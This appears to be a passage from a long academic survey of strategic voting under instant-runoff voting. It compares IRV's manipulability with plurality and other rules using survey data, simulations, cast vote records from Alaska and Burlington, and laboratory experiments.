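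Plurality gives voters in this electorate fewer chances to gain from a false ballot. With the same beliefs about first choices, a C supporter should desert C only if her second choice is worth more than about 0.69, and supporters of A and B should never desert. If *v* were spread evenly between 0 and 1 in every group, about 24 percent of voters could expect to gain from a false ballot under IRV, compared with 9 percent under plurality. The average gain would be more than three times as large under IRV.

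That result depends on a close three-way race. In the package's plurality example, A is expected to get 40 percent of the vote, B 35 and C 25. A C supporter whose second choice is B should then vote for B if she values B at more than about 0.20, because a tie for first place would most likely be between A and B. Under IRV, her sincere ballot would transfer to B if C were eliminated. Whether plurality or IRV gives voters more reason to misreport their preferences therefore depends on what real electorates look like.

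### Preferences from 160 surveys

Eggers and Tobias Nowacki used data from 160 election surveys, covering about 220,000 voters, to estimate how much voters can expect to gain by voting strategically. They define a voting rule's susceptibility as the expected benefit of casting the best possible ballot instead of a sincere one, which is zero for a voter whose best ballot is sincere. *How much of an incentive to vote strategically is there in instant runoff voting?* summarizes their full analysis, *Susceptibility to Strategic Voting* (2024).

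They calculated the benefit for every voter in every survey under plurality and under IRV, then averaged across surveys. They varied their assumptions about how precisely voters can anticipate the result and how many of the other voters are strategic. They modeled the second assumption through a series of polls. The first poll reflects sincere preferences, some voters respond to it, the next poll reflects their new ballots, and so on. A voter's beliefs are therefore about the ballots others will cast, which may differ from those voters' true preferences.

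When voters have fairly precise beliefs about how others will vote, and few others vote strategically, the average expected gain from voting strategically is about five times larger under plurality than under instant-runoff voting. The gap widens when beliefs are less precise and strategic voting is more common. The main conclusions also hold if the voting system affects voters' preferences or the number of parties.

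When beliefs are precise and everyone else is sincere, the proportion of voters who could gain something by voting strategically is higher on average under IRV than under plurality, and much higher in some electorates. The average gain includes voters who gain nothing. So if more voters gain under IRV but the overall average is only a fifth as large, the average gain among those who benefit must be less than a fifth of that under plurality.

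This is stronger evidence about real elections than the Impartial Culture results, because the preferences come from actual voters and the calculation allows for uncertainty. The fivefold figure depends, however, on measuring how much each voter prefers one candidate to another. Averaging also assumes that different people's utilities are comparable, and Eggers and Vivyan acknowledge that this kind of assumption is difficult, if not impossible, to test. Calculating the proportion of voters who gain does not require comparing utilities between people. Using the same voters for both rules also limits the problem, since someone who exaggerates her ratings does so under both.

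### Why the opportunities shrink

A voter who compromises by ranking her second choice first predicts that her favorite would lose the final round and that her second choice would win it. The less precise her beliefs about how others will vote, the less she can rely on these predictions.

In the example with 15,000 voters, some near-ties between B and C for last place could change the winner. The table shows which outcomes depend on them if the expected shares stay the same but precision falls from 85 to 10, as though the voter had seen only ten ballots.

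| Who would beat A in the final | Precision 85 | Precision 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Only B | 92% | 69% |
| Both B and C | 7% | 19% |
| Only C | 1% | 12% |

C's supporter gains from helping B in the first case and loses in the other two. Counting only these near-ties, she expects to gain from compromising if B is worth more than 0.08 to her at a precision of 85, or more than 0.35 at a precision of 10. Under plurality, she only has to judge which candidates are most likely to tie for first place, because there is no later contest to predict.

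Strategic voting by others also has opposite effects under the two rules. In the 100-voter election, L has 37 first choices, M has 23 and R has 40. Under plurality, M's supporters have reason to desert M, and once some do, M is even less likely to tie for first place, which gives the rest a stronger reason to leave. *Trembling toward Duverger* (2026) studies voters who all respond at once to the previous count, allowing for small random errors by others. With three candidates and a gap of at least two votes between second and third place, the third candidate's supporters switch to whichever of the leading two they prefer, everyone else votes as before, and the result is stable. In this election, 12 of M's supporters would switch to L and 11 to R, so R would beat L by 51 to 49.

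IRV reaches the same result from sincere ballots by transferring M's votes. L's supporters then have a reason to compromise, but that reason weakens as more of them do so. With 20 compromisers, M has 43 first choices to L's 17 and is in no danger of elimination, so one more or one fewer false ballot would not change the result. If voters expect many others to compromise, they have much less to gain by joining them.

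### Chances of a decisive vote

In *The Probability of Casting a Pivotal Vote in an Instant Runoff Voting Election*, Baltz (2025) appears to reach a different conclusion. He derives the probability that a ballot changes the winner under IRV, for any number of candidates and any limit on how many a voter may rank. His simulations give similar probabilities for IRV and plurality, and he suggests that the two systems may give voters similar opportunities to vote strategically.

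He calls a ballot directly pivotal if ranking a candidate makes that candidate win, and indirectly pivotal if ranking one candidate makes another win. He illustrates the second case with invented ballots for Alaska's 2022 congressional election.

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | Bye | Begich | Palin | Peltola |
| 30,000 | Begich | Bye | Palin | Peltola |
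| 60,000 | Palin | Peltola | Begich | Bye |
| 120,000 | Peltola | Bye | Begich | Palin |

Bye loses every tie-break and Palin wins every one. Without an extra ballot, Bye drops out first, then Begich, and Palin ties with Peltola at 120,000 and wins. If one more person votes for Bye, then Begich, then Palin, Begich drops out first, his ballots bring Bye to 60,001 votes, and Palin drops out with 60,000. Palin's ballots pass to Peltola, so the extra vote changes the winner from Palin to Peltola, the only candidate that voter did not rank.

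In an earlier version, first posted in 2022, Baltz offers indirect pivotality as a possible reason to limit how many candidates voters can rank. But a ballot that ranks fewer candidates also stops counting sooner, so a limit would take away direct influence too.

Baltz compares casting a ballot with staying at home, whereas Eggers and Nowacki compare the best ballot with a sincere one. A sincere ballot can also be pivotal, so a high probability of changing the winner doesn't necessarily give anyone a reason to misreport their preferences. Baltz counts a ballot as pivotal only if it changes the overall winner, while Eggers and Nowacki work through ties round by round. This difference doesn't affect expected utility, because a voter gains nothing from changing who is eliminated if the winner stays the same. Under common assumptions, Baltz's formula gives the same result as theirs for a near-tie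 between the two finalists in a three-candidate election.

The two measures can differ widely, as in the example with 15,000 voters. Compared with abstaining, a sincere ballot has a similar chance of changing the winner under both rules. The last two columns give the expected gain from switching to B when *v* is 0.5, in millionths of the difference between the best and worst outcomes.

| True ranking | Sincere ballot pivotal per million, IRV | Sincere ballot pivotal per million, plurality | Gain from compromise, IRV | Gain from compromise, plurality |
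|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 228 | 305 | −146 | −260 |
| C, B, A | 259 | 181 | +88 | −73 |

The pivotal probabilities for C's supporter differ by less than half, but she expects to gain from compromising under IRV and not under plurality. Strategic incentives can therefore differ greatly, in either direction, even when pivotal probabilities are similar, so Baltz's results do not contradict the fivefold gap.

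His simulations are also highly stylized. They use 1,000 voters and three to five candidates, with preferences either spread evenly or concentrated so that half the electorate shares one ranking. For each election, he adds up the pivotal probabilities of every possible ballot. With five candidates, IRV has 120 complete rankings and plurality has five possible votes, so the total is hard to interpret as one voter's chance of being pivotal. To keep the equations manageable, he treats the vote totals in different rounds as independent. In a real count they are closely related, since a candidate keeps all her votes from one round to the next.

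The earlier version concludes that IRV "does not actually increase or decrease voters' incentives to vote strategically". The published letter makes the weaker claim about opportunities, which is all the simulations can support. The general formula is probably more useful than the simulations because researchers can apply it to surveys with more than three or four candidates.

### When everyone is strategic

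Game theorists look for an equilibrium, a set of ballots that nobody has reason to change given everyone else's. The most basic version, Nash equilibrium, considers changes by one voter at a time. *A Local-Dominance Theory of Voting Equilibria* (2014) explains why this version is of little use for plurality. With three or more voters, almost any set of votes is an equilibrium, even some that elect the candidate everyone likes least. IRV has the same problem. If all 100 voters rank L first, no single voter can stop L from winning, so even R's supporters have nothing to gain by changing their ballots.

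A stricter test is whether any coalition could change its ballots and elect someone all its members prefer. Under IRV, ties aside, there is a set of ballots from which no coalition can gain this way exactly when there is a Condorcet winner. If anyone else is elected, a majority prefers some other candidate and can elect that candidate instead. But if every voter ranks the Condorcet winner first, any coalition that prefers someone else is a minority, and the remaining majority still elects the Condorcet winner.

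In the election with L, M and R, a more natural equilibrium of this kind arises when eight of L's supporters compromise and M wins. Only L's 37 supporters prefer L to M, and L would lose a final against either rival. R's 40 supporters could eliminate M by giving L a few votes, but with those votes L would beat R. No coalition can get a result its members prefer to M's victory, although eight of the ballots are insincere.

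The same argument applies to plurality, so the two rules do not differ under this test in who can win. They do differ in how much insincere voting an equilibrium requires. When there is a Super Condorcet Winner, sincere ballots pass the test under IRV but often fail it under plurality.

Laurent Bouton's 2013 article *A Theory of Strategic Voting in Runoff Elections* models three-candidate elections with a separate second round. He finds equilibria in which only two candidates receive votes, and shows that an equilibrium with sincere voting does not always exist. The two-candidate equilibria have no good counterpart under IRV. In a two-round election, if nearly everyone votes for A or B, a C supporter may want to help her second choice win outright in the first round, because a second round could produce an upset. Under IRV, her ballot passes to her second choice when C is eliminated and counts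 fully between A and B, so she has almost no reason to desert C.

In laboratory experiments, Bouton, Gallego and colleagues found no significant difference between two-round elections and plurality in who won or in voters' welfare. They attribute this to strong pressure to coordinate under both systems. That pressure is much weaker under IRV when the third candidate is far behind.

Sincere voting may fail under IRV as it may in two-round elections, because both systems choose the finalists by first-choice counts. *Voter Beliefs and Strategic Voting in Two-Round Elections* describes a kind of strategic voting that plurality lacks, in which supporters of a leading candidate vote for someone else because their favorite polls badly for the second round. L's supporters face the same situation under IRV.

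Pushover, however, is much more attractive with two separate rounds. In the example with 15,000 voters, an A supporter who likes C least cannot expect to gain by ranking C first, mainly because her ballot may elect C in a final against A. With a separate second round, she would avoid that risk by voting for A in the final. Assuming that nobody wins outright in the first round and everyone votes sincerely in the second, her first-round vote for C would raise A's chance of winning by about 57 in a million and lower B's by about 27. She could therefore expect to gain no matter how much she valued B.

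## How often simulated and recorded elections could have been manipulated

Compromise and pushover work only when votes are arranged in particular ways, and surveys and recorded ballots give some idea of how often that happens. A coalition could have overturned the IRV result about 2 to 4 percent of the time in three-candidate contests built from surveys, in film ratings and in American political ballots, far below the rates under Impartial Culture. But the rate rises with the number of candidates, and it exceeds 20 percent in six-candidate contests built from American surveys.

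### Simulated electorates

In an early comparison published in 1985, John Chamberlin simulated four-candidate elections under plurality, Borda, Coombs' rule and IRV, using both Impartial Culture and a spatial model. According to Green-Armytage, IRV was the least manipulable of the four in both models and Borda was the most. In some settings under Impartial Culture, coalitions could manipulate the other three rules in every trial.

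Green-Armytage compared eight rules using voter preferences from three sources. The first is a spatial model in which voters and candidates follow the same normal distribution over one or more independent issues. The second is Impartial Culture. He generated 10,000 elections for each setting of these two artificial models. The third source is the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey that asks people to rate politicians from 0 to 100. He used 21,474 responses from 1968 to 2008 and treated every possible set of three to six politicians rated in the same presidential election year as a contest, which produced 931 contests with three candidates and 1,764 with six.

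The table gives the percentage of elections that a coalition could manipulate. The artificial electorates have 99 voters.

| Source of preferences | Candidates | IRV | Two-round runoff | Minimax | Plurality | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, one issue | 3 | 17.1 | 18.1 | 15.3 | 28.2 | 50.9 |
| Spatial, four issues | 3 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 19.8 | 21.2 | 44.9 |
| Impartial Culture | 3 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 95.1 | 95.1 | 99.0 |
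| American surveys | 3 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 28.0 | 28.9 | 55.3 |
| Spatial, one issue | 6 | 73.3 | 70.8 | 74.2 | 84.9 | 99.8 |
| Spatial, four issues | 6 | 18.5 | 35.8 | 48.6 | 73.6 | 90.9 |
| Impartial Culture | 6 | 58.5 | 98.4 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 |
| American surveys | 6 | 22.1 | 27.6 | 56.8 | 69.6 | 92.1 |

With 999 voters under Impartial Culture, IRV could be manipulated in 16.6, 34.1, 48.9 and 60.7 percent of elections with three, four, five and six candidates. These rates are all within two percentage points of the limits that de Panafieu and colleagues later derived. In the spatial model, the number of voters made only a modest difference.

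With three candidates, IRV's rate fell from 17.1 percent with one issue to 6.5 percent with two, 3.1 percent with four and 1.2 percent with sixteen. When there is only one issue, the candidates stand on a line, so one of any three is always between the other two and can be eliminated for having too few first choices, as M is in the 100-voter election. This becomes rarer when candidates differ on several issues. With one issue, IRV has no real advantage over minimax, so it would not be especially resistant to manipulation if a single left–right division explained nearly all voting.

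The survey contests look more like the model with four issues. For three, four, five and six candidates, IRV's manipulability rates were 3.1, 7.9, 13.2 and 22.1 percent in the surveys, compared with 3.1, 7.0, 11.8 and 18.5 percent in that model. If everyone who preferred a challenger had compromised, it would have worked under IRV in 2.0 percent of survey contests with three candidates and 13.8 percent of those with six, compared with 29.1 and 70.4 percent under plurality.

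IRV becomes much easier to manipulate when there are very many candidates. Green-Armytage tested a simple plan in which everyone who prefers a challenger to the winner compromises in the challenger's favor. With four issues and 99 voters, the plan succeeded in 21.0 percent of elections with 10 candidates, 50.4 percent with 20 and 71.5 percent with 30. Coalitions can also use more complicated plans, so the full manipulability rates must be at least this high.

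Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015), in *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules*, compared 54 rules in three-candidate elections. Their main source was the Politbarometer, a roughly monthly survey in which Germans rate politicians. They built 126,637 contests from 610 surveys between 1977 and 2008, which had a median of 1,012 respondents. Coalitions could manipulate 2.0 percent of the contests under IRV, 15.4 percent under minimax, 22.5 percent under plurality, 28.1 percent under approval voting and 37.7 percent under Borda.

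One group of these rules isolates the effect of eliminating candidates based on first choices. Each rule gives a candidate one point for each first place and a fixed fraction of a point for each second place (zero in IRV), eliminates the lowest scorer, and elects whichever of the other two a majority prefers.

| Points for a second place | Manipulable contests |
|---|---|
| 0 (IRV) | 2.0% |
| 0.1 | 2.6% |
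| 0.3 | 6.1% |
| 0.5 (Baldwin) | 15.6% |
| 1 (Coombs) | 34.3% |

The last round is the same under all these rules, so the differences must come from how they eliminate candidates. When second-place rankings help a candidate survive, burying a strong rival can help to eliminate them.

Green-Armytage and colleagues repeated the comparison with Impartial Culture, Impartial Anonymous Culture, spatial models with one and eight issues, and two American surveys. The surveys, the eight-issue model and Impartial Anonymous Culture gave very similar results. Impartial Culture and the one-issue model, which the researchers consider the least realistic, gave different ones. In the one-issue model, only the two outermost candidates can be anyone's last choice, which is inconsistent with how people rank actual politicians.

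Survey respondents have no obvious reason to misstate their ratings, which is a clear advantage over real ballots. But three politicians taken from a survey list may be less evenly matched than three who each decided a race was worth entering, in which case the survey rates would understate how often contested elections could be manipulated.

### Monotonicity failure needs a close race

With three candidates, monotonicity failures are at most as common as manipulable elections. Every downward failure is an opportunity for pushover. In an upward failure, the winner gains support and then loses the last round to the candidate who had been third. The winner was no stronger against that candidate before the gain, so a majority already preferred the third-placed candidate and could have compromised. Monotonicity failures therefore occur in at most 17.1 percent of the one-issue elections with 99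 voters and three candidates, 6.5 percent of those with two issues and 2.0 percent of the German contests.

An upward failure also requires the third-placed candidate to be fairly strong. Suppose A wins, B is second and C is third with *c* of the *n* first choices. After A gains support, B must have no more than *c* votes, or C would still drop out. A must have no more than n/2, or A would win outright. C has at most *c*. The three counts add up to *n*, so

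n ≤ n/2 + 2c, which means c ≥ n/4.

In the 100-voter election, M has only 23 first choices, so no upward failure is possible. R would need to take 15 votes from L to bring L below M, but would then have 55 votes and win immediately.

A downward failure requires the sincere winner to have less than a third of the first choices, because that candidate must come last once the false ballots are counted. The sincere winner therefore needs transfers from the third-placed candidate to reach a majority against the other finalist, so the third-placed candidate must have more than a sixth of the first choices.

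Under Impartial Culture, large three-candidate elections nearly always meet these conditions on first choices, and every majority cycle then produces an upward failure. If A beats B in the last round of an election with a cycle, A must lose head-to-head to C, who was eliminated first. B's first-choice lead over C is tiny compared with the sixth of the electorate who rank B, A, C. If enough of those voters move A to first place, B is eliminated instead and C beats A. About 8.8 percent of large elections under this model have cycles and 16.9 percent are manipulable, so the rate of monotonicity failure lies between those figures.

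### Film ratings and political ballots

Durand tested IRV on two collections of recorded preferences: Netflix ratings, with the films as candidates, and ballots that FairVote collected from political elections.

| | Netflix | FairVote |
|---|---|---|
| Original profiles | 2,243 | 162 |
| Profiles tested, including perturbed copies | 11,215 | 10,044 |
| Candidates | 3 to 11 | 3 to 11 |
| Voters | 1,000 to 91,880 | 1,560 to 299,107 |
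| Condorcet winner exists | 99.30% | 99.98% |
| Super Condorcet Winner exists | 94.05% | 96.20% |
| IRV immune to manipulation | 95.87% | 96.30% |

Coalitions could manipulate IRV in 4.1 percent of the Netflix profiles and 3.7 percent of the FairVote profiles. In both collections, at least 98 percent of the immune profiles have a Super Condorcet Winner. Lacking one is a less reliable sign that a profile is manipulable. About 382 FairVote profiles have no Super Condorcet Winner, and all but about 10 of them are manipulable. About 667 Netflix profiles have none, and roughly 200 of those are immune. The equivalence that de Panafieu and colleagues proved for large electorates under Impartial Culture holds almost exactly in the political data and less well for films.

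In 2026, Durand compared IRV with the other standard rules on the same data. In the Netflix profiles, IRV's manipulability rate stays below 12 percent for every number of candidates from 3 to 11. With 11 candidates, the limiting rate under Impartial Culture is 91.1 percent, so this model predicts the rate in these data very poorly.

Plurality with runoff becomes more manipulable than Maximin at seven or eight candidates, close to the nine that his thresholds for Perturbed Culture predict. Maximin, Ranked Pairs and Schulze, which share a threshold, have rates within half a percentage point of each other among profiles with at least five candidates. The FairVote profiles are substantially less manipulable on average than the Netflix profiles, but the rules rank in much the same order.

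### How far to trust these percentages

The political evidence is weaker than the number of profiles suggests, because the FairVote collection contains 62 profiles for every original election, and slightly perturbed copies of one election are not independent evidence. A rate of 3.7 percent is equivalent to 6 manipulable elections out of 162. If those 162 were a random sample of IRV elections, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 8 percent, but they are not a random sample because they come from places that adopted IRV and published their ballots. The Netflix figure is based on more original profiles, but choosing films involves no parties, campaigns or rival camps of voters.

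Many voters in the FairVote data left lower places blank, and Durand completed their rankings at random. This is a fairly neutral choice for IRV. If a ballot ranks none of the *k* candidates in some set, a random completion gives each of them a 1/k chance of being ranked highest in that set. Candidates who were above average among the ballots that still counted therefore usually remain above average, and a Super Condorcet Winner usually keeps that status. But random completion invents preferences, so it can add voters to a coalition who may have been indifferent. It also hides any pattern in the missing preferences. If most people who ranked only one Republican preferred the other Republican to the Democrat, a random completion would understate the second Republican's support.

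*Simpler Than You Think* (Deshpande, Garg and Jacobson, 2026) studied 110 American elections and completed the exhausted ballots using several models of voters' preferences. In 107 of them, filling in the missing rankings was very unlikely to change the winner. This suggests that missing rankings seldom decide who wins, though they could still affect who would have a reason to manipulate.

The assumption that recorded ballots are sincere is harder to check. Suppose 20 of L's supporters compromise in the 100-voter election. The recorded first choices are then 43 for M, 40 for R and 17 for L. M beats both rivals head to head and has more than a third of the first choices, so M is a Super Condorcet Winner on these ballots. A researcher would classify the election as immune, although a coalition had manipulated it. Successful compromises tend to hide manipulability in this way, but false ballots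 can also make an immune election look manipulable, so the bias could go either way.

### Alaska, August 2022

Alaska used IRV for the first time in a special election for its seat in the US House of Representatives. The candidates were the Democrat Mary Peltola and two Republicans, Nick Begich and former governor Sarah Palin. *A Majority Rule Philosophy for Instant Runoff Voting* (2023) gives the totals for each type of ballot.

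| First choice | Second choice | Ballots |
|---|---|---|
| Peltola | Begich | 47,407 |
| Peltola | Palin | 4,645 |
| Peltola | none | 23,747 |
| Palin | Begich | 34,049 |
| Palin | Peltola | 3,652 |
| Palin | none | 21,272 |
| Begich | Palin | 27,053 |
| Begich | Peltola | 15,467 |
| Begich | none | 11,290 |

Peltola had 75,799 first choices, Palin 58,973 and Begich 53,810. Begich dropped out, and Peltola beat Palin by 91,266 to 86,026. Yet Begich would have beaten Peltola by 87,859 to 79,451 and Palin by 101,217 to 63,618. He was the Condorcet winner, as Clelland (2023), in *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election*, also found from the cast vote record, the anonymous file of every ballot. (His 87,859 supporters against Peltola were 46.6 percent of all voters. They were a majority only of those who ranked at least one of the two.)

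The 34,049 voters who ranked Palin first and Begich second could have changed this. Palin led Begich by 5,163 first choices, and each one of these voters who put Begich first instead would have closed that gap by two. If 2,582 of them had done so, about one in thirteen or 1.4 percent of the electorate, Palin would have been eliminated and Begich would have won. Begich would also have won if all 34,049 had done so. No coalition could have elected Palin. For her to avoid facing Peltola in the last round, she and Begich would each have needed more than Peltola's 75,799 votes, and together they had only 112,783.

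The same ballots contain an upward monotonicity failure. *A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House* (2022) considers 6,000 voters moving Peltola to first place. If they come from the people who ranked only Palin, Palin falls to 52,973 first choices and is eliminated, and Begich beats Peltola by 87,859 to 85,451. Peltola would have lost if any number of these voters from 5,164 to 8,407 had moved her to first place.

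The election also had a no-show paradox. If between 5,164 and 8,407 of the voters who ranked Palin first and Begich second had stayed at home, Begich, whom they preferred to Peltola, would have won. As in the 100-voter election, abstention takes twice as many voters as compromise and fails if too many abstain.

By the 2022 paper's count, this was the third monotonicity failure among hundreds of American IRV elections and the first documented no-show paradox. If the counts covered every election, well under one in a hundred had a monotonicity failure. The rate among close three-way races must be higher, because most elections could not produce an upward failure. Begich had 28.5 percent of first choices, just above the quarter required for such a failure.

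### Burlington, 2009

Burlington, Vermont, elected its mayor by IRV in 2009, and its voters later repealed the system. After two minor candidates were eliminated, Kurt Wright had 3,297 votes, Bob Kiss 2,982 and Andy Montroll 2,554, according to *The Curious Case of the 2021 Minneapolis Ward 2 City Council Election* (2021). Montroll was eliminated next, and Kiss beat Wright. Montroll was the Condorcet winner, since he would have beaten Kiss by 4,067 to 3,477 and Wright by 4,597 to 3,668 head to head.

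Of the 4,067 voters who preferred Montroll to Kiss, 1,513 had ballots counting for Wright when three candidates remained. They were in the same position as the Alaskans who ranked Palin first and Begich second. Wright led Montroll by 743 votes, so if 372 of these voters had ranked Montroll first, Wright would have been eliminated and Montroll would have beaten Kiss. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* records this as a compromise failure.

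It also describes how Kiss could have lost by gaining support. Suppose 450 people who voted only for Wright, and 300 who ranked Wright first and Kiss second, had all ranked Kiss first instead. Wright would have fallen to 2,547 votes, seven fewer than Montroll, and been eliminated. Montroll would then have beaten Kiss by 4,067 to 3,927.

Abstention would not have worked. To bring Wright below Montroll, 744 of the 1,513 Wright voters who preferred Montroll to Kiss would have had to stay at home. Montroll would then have lost to Kiss by 3,323 votes to 3,477.

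| | Alaska 2022 | Burlington 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes when three candidates remained | 188,582 | 8,833 |
| Condorcet winner's share of them | 28.5% | 28.9% |
| Voters who could compromise for the Condorcet winner | 34,049 | 1,513 |
| Compromises needed | 2,582 | 372 |
| As a share of all votes | 1.4% | 4.2% |
| Fewest new first choices that could defeat the winner | 5,164 | 744 |
| Abstentions that elect the Condorcet winner | 5,164 to 8,407 | none |

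In both elections, the compromise would have taken little organization. The difficulty would have been persuading voters to abandon their favorite, who was second in Alaska and leading in Burlington. These voters would have had to accept that their favorite was going to lose the last round, and in Alaska the margin in that round was only 3 percentage points.

### How often the Condorcet winner loses

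Elections like these two are rare. An article for the *Washington and Lee Law Review*, whose abstract appears on the Election Law Blog, examines almost 200 IRV races outside the United States and finds that IRV "almost always elects the Condorcet winner". It draws the same conclusion about American elections from earlier research. *BallotRank* (2026) examines 538 American ranked elections, 536 of which had a Condorcet winner. It discusses two, including Burlington's, in which IRV did not elect that candidate. If there were no others, the Condorcet winner lost in about 0.4 percent of those 536 elections.

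Many of the elections in such counts had only one or two candidates, so any majority system would have elected the Condorcet winner. FairVote's *All RCV Elections in the Bay Area So Far Have Produced Condorcet Winners* reports that 27 winners in its data ran unopposed and 29 had a single opponent. The failure rate must be higher in elections with three serious candidates than overall, though the Condorcet winner evidently wins most of those too.

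An election can also be manipulable when its Condorcet winner wins, so a low rate of Condorcet winners losing doesn't imply a low manipulability rate. Oakland's 2010 mayoral election elected its Condorcet winner, Jean Quan, but *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States* still records a compromise failure there, so some coalition could have elected someone else. If Condorcet winners lose in well under 1 percent of American elections while 3.7 percent of the FairVote profiles are manipulable, the Condorcet winner probably won most of the manipulable elections, as in Oakland, rather than losing, as in Alaska. To manipulate an election like Oakland's, a coalition has to eliminate a candidate who beats every rival head to head, and a large part of the electorate has reason to oppose it.

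Some older simulations are much less favorable to IRV than these records. In 1978, Chamberlin and Michael Cohen published results for simulated elections with four candidates and four issues, varying how widely the candidates were dispersed. The reform website Accurate Democracy reproduces these results.

| Model | IRV elects the Condorcet winner, 21 voters | 1,000 voters |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial Culture | 92% | 92% |
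| Spatial, low dispersion | 72% | 32% |
| Spatial, medium dispersion | 75% | 60% |
| Spatial, high dispersion | 90% | 84% |

With 1,000 voters and candidates close together, IRV fails to elect the Condorcet winner in about two-thirds of elections, and every one of those elections is manipulable. IRV probably fails this often because the squeeze that eliminates M is strongest when the candidates are close together. With only 21 voters, random variation often keeps the squeezed candidate from being eliminated.

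In Green-Armytage's spatial model, where candidates are as widely dispersed as voters, coalitions could manipulate only 7.0 percent of elections with four candidates and four issues. The dispersion of candidates can therefore matter more than any other assumption in these models. Failures are scarce in recorded elections, which is good evidence that candidates have not often clustered. They could still do so in the future, because parties choose candidates partly with the voting rule in mind.

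### Cast vote records from Maine, New York and Alaska

Maine's June 2026 Democratic primary for governor was a four-way race close enough to test IRV. In *A ranked-choice election in Maine*, Rosenman (2026) used the cast vote record to compare the leading candidates head to head. Hannah Pingree won the count and was also the Condorcet winner among the top four. She beat Shenna Bellows by 44 percent to 41, Nirav Shah by 50 to 39 and Troy Jackson by 52 to 33, with the remaining ballots ranking neither candidate.

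Pingree's share of the continuing ballots was above average in every round before the last, at 23 percent with five candidates, 26 percent with four and 36 percent with three. With four left, she was only about 2,100 votes above the average. A Super Condorcet Winner must also be above average in sets of candidates that the sincere count never reaches, and one of these was close to occurring. Bellows was eliminated 548 votes behind Jackson, so if 275 of Jackson's supporters had ranked her first, he would have been eliminated instead, leaving Pingree, Bellows and Shah. Bellows would have lost a final against Pingree but beaten Shah by 45 percent to 43, so those voters could have changed the winner only if Pingree had come last of the three. The round totals and head-to-head results are not enough to determine whether she would have.

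Deshpande and colleagues looked for complicated strategies in a larger set of records, including 54 of New York City's 2021 Democratic primaries and 52 of Alaska's 2024 statewide elections. For each losing candidate, they computed the smallest number of extra ballots that would produce a win. Below a limit of 20 percent additional ballots, no other strategy, such as adding ballots for a weak rival, took fewer extra ballots than adding them for the candidate directly in any single-winner contest they analyzed.

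This is reassuring about campaigns that try to increase turnout, but it does not rule out pushover. In the pushover example, where C beats A by 51 to 49, three new ballots for A would elect A, one fewer than the four new ballots for B needed to get B past C. If no new voters are available, A's existing supporters cannot add to A's total because they already rank A first, but four of them can still elect A by ranking B first instead.

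## How people vote in experiments and surveys

A count of manipulable elections shows where a false ranking could have worked, but not whether anyone tried one. Recorded ballots don't show this either, because nobody knows the voters' true rankings. Experimenters get around this by paying participants according to who wins. The payments set each participant's preferences, which researchers can then compare with the ballot.

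These experiments bear on a common argument for IRV, that voters who can't work out the strategic ballot will vote sincerely instead. In *How Do People Vote Under Instant Runoff Voting*, Dellis and Kröger (2024) quote Britain's Electoral Reform Society, which promises "no more tactical voting" under the system, and a 2006 book by Farrell and McAllister, which reports a consensus that strategic voting declines as electoral systems become more complex.

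### Groups of 21 and 63 voters

*Strategic, sincere, and heuristic voting under four election rules* (Van der Straeten, Laslier and colleagues, 2010) reports on 23 sessions with 734 participants in Paris, Lille and Montreal. Each group had 21 or about 63 people. Five candidates, A to E, stood at points 1, 6, 10, 14 and 19 on a scale from 0 to 20, and each participant was given a position on the same scale. Participants earned 20 euros or Canadian dollars, minus one for each unit of distance between their position and the winner's. A group voted four times in a row under one rule, seeing the results each time, then drew new positions and moved on to another rule. Only four sessions, all in Paris with groups of 21, included IRV.

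A vote counts as strategic in this study if it maximizes the voter's expected payment given how the others vote, allowing for a small chance that one of them makes a mistake. A sincere vote goes to the nearest candidate. The researchers also tested rules of thumb in which people vote for the nearest of the two or three leading candidates. The table shows how often each model predicted votes correctly in the first and fourth elections of a series. (Approval voting, the fourth rule, lets people vote for as many candidates as they like.)

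| Rule | Strategic | Sincere | Rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 54%, then 87% | 69%, then 45% | 50%, then 80% (top two) |
| Two rounds | 54%, then 63% | 74%, then 55% | 64%, then 76% (top three) |
| Approval | 87%, then 87% | – | – |
| IRV | not tested | 96%, then 89% of pairs | not tested |

In experiments by Van der Straeten and colleagues, participants quickly learned to stop voting for weak candidates under plurality. The researchers concluded that people vote sincerely under IRV. However, they did not calculate which IRV ballots would have been strategic, a task they call "a mathematical puzzle", so the share of strategic ballots is unknown.

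The evidence for that is weaker than it looks, because the IRV percentages are of pairs of candidates rather than ballots. Over all four elections, participants put 91 percent of pairs in their true order, or about 0.9 reversed pairs per ballot. If every insincere ballot had just one reversed pair, only about a tenth of the ballots would be completely sincere. If a few people reversed their whole rankings instead, about nine tenths could be. A compromise between neighboring candidates reverses only one pair, so many ballots could contain one even with 91 percent of pairs in their true order.

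The participants also had little to gain from compromising. Once the two extreme candidates are out, sincere ballots give B and D eight votes each and the centrist C at most five, so C is eliminated just as M is in the 100-voter election. Two of D's eight voters could prevent this and elect C by ranking C above D. But B and D are so evenly matched that the person at position 10 decides the last round, and anyone at D's position or further right would earn exactly as much from C winning as they could expect from an even chance of B or D. D's voters had a better reason to switch if they had just seen B win, and B won 11 of the 16 IRV elections. The drop from 96 to 89 percent may mean that some people were learning to compromise. If so, there were too few of them to elect C, who never won despite being the Condorcet winner.

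### One voter and three known ballots

Dellis and Kröger designed their experiment to identify the best ballot exactly. Each of 104 participants in Montreal and Quebec City voted alongside three computerized voters, after seeing how those three had voted. The participant earned 40 Canadian dollars if A won, 30 for B, 20 for C and, in elections with four candidates, 10 for D. Ties were broken at random, and all participants had to pass a comprehension test before voting. A ballot is optimal, and so consistent with strategic voting, if no other ranking has a higher expected payment given the three computerized ballots.

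The participants faced six profiles, chosen so that their own ballot always mattered. They voted twice in a row on each profile under IRV and twice under Borda, for a total of 24 elections, and one of these determined their pay. The table gives the results of the first attempts and counts the optimal ballots under each rule separately.

| The other three ballots | Best under IRV | Optimal, IRV | Optimal, Borda | Sincere, IRV | Top two swapped, IRV | Top two swapped, Borda |
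|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCA, CAB, CBA | B first | 49.0% | 51.9% | 18.3% | 39.4% | 51.9% |
| BCDA, DBAC, DACB | B first | 62.6% | 62.5% | 9.6% | 46.2% | 53.8% |
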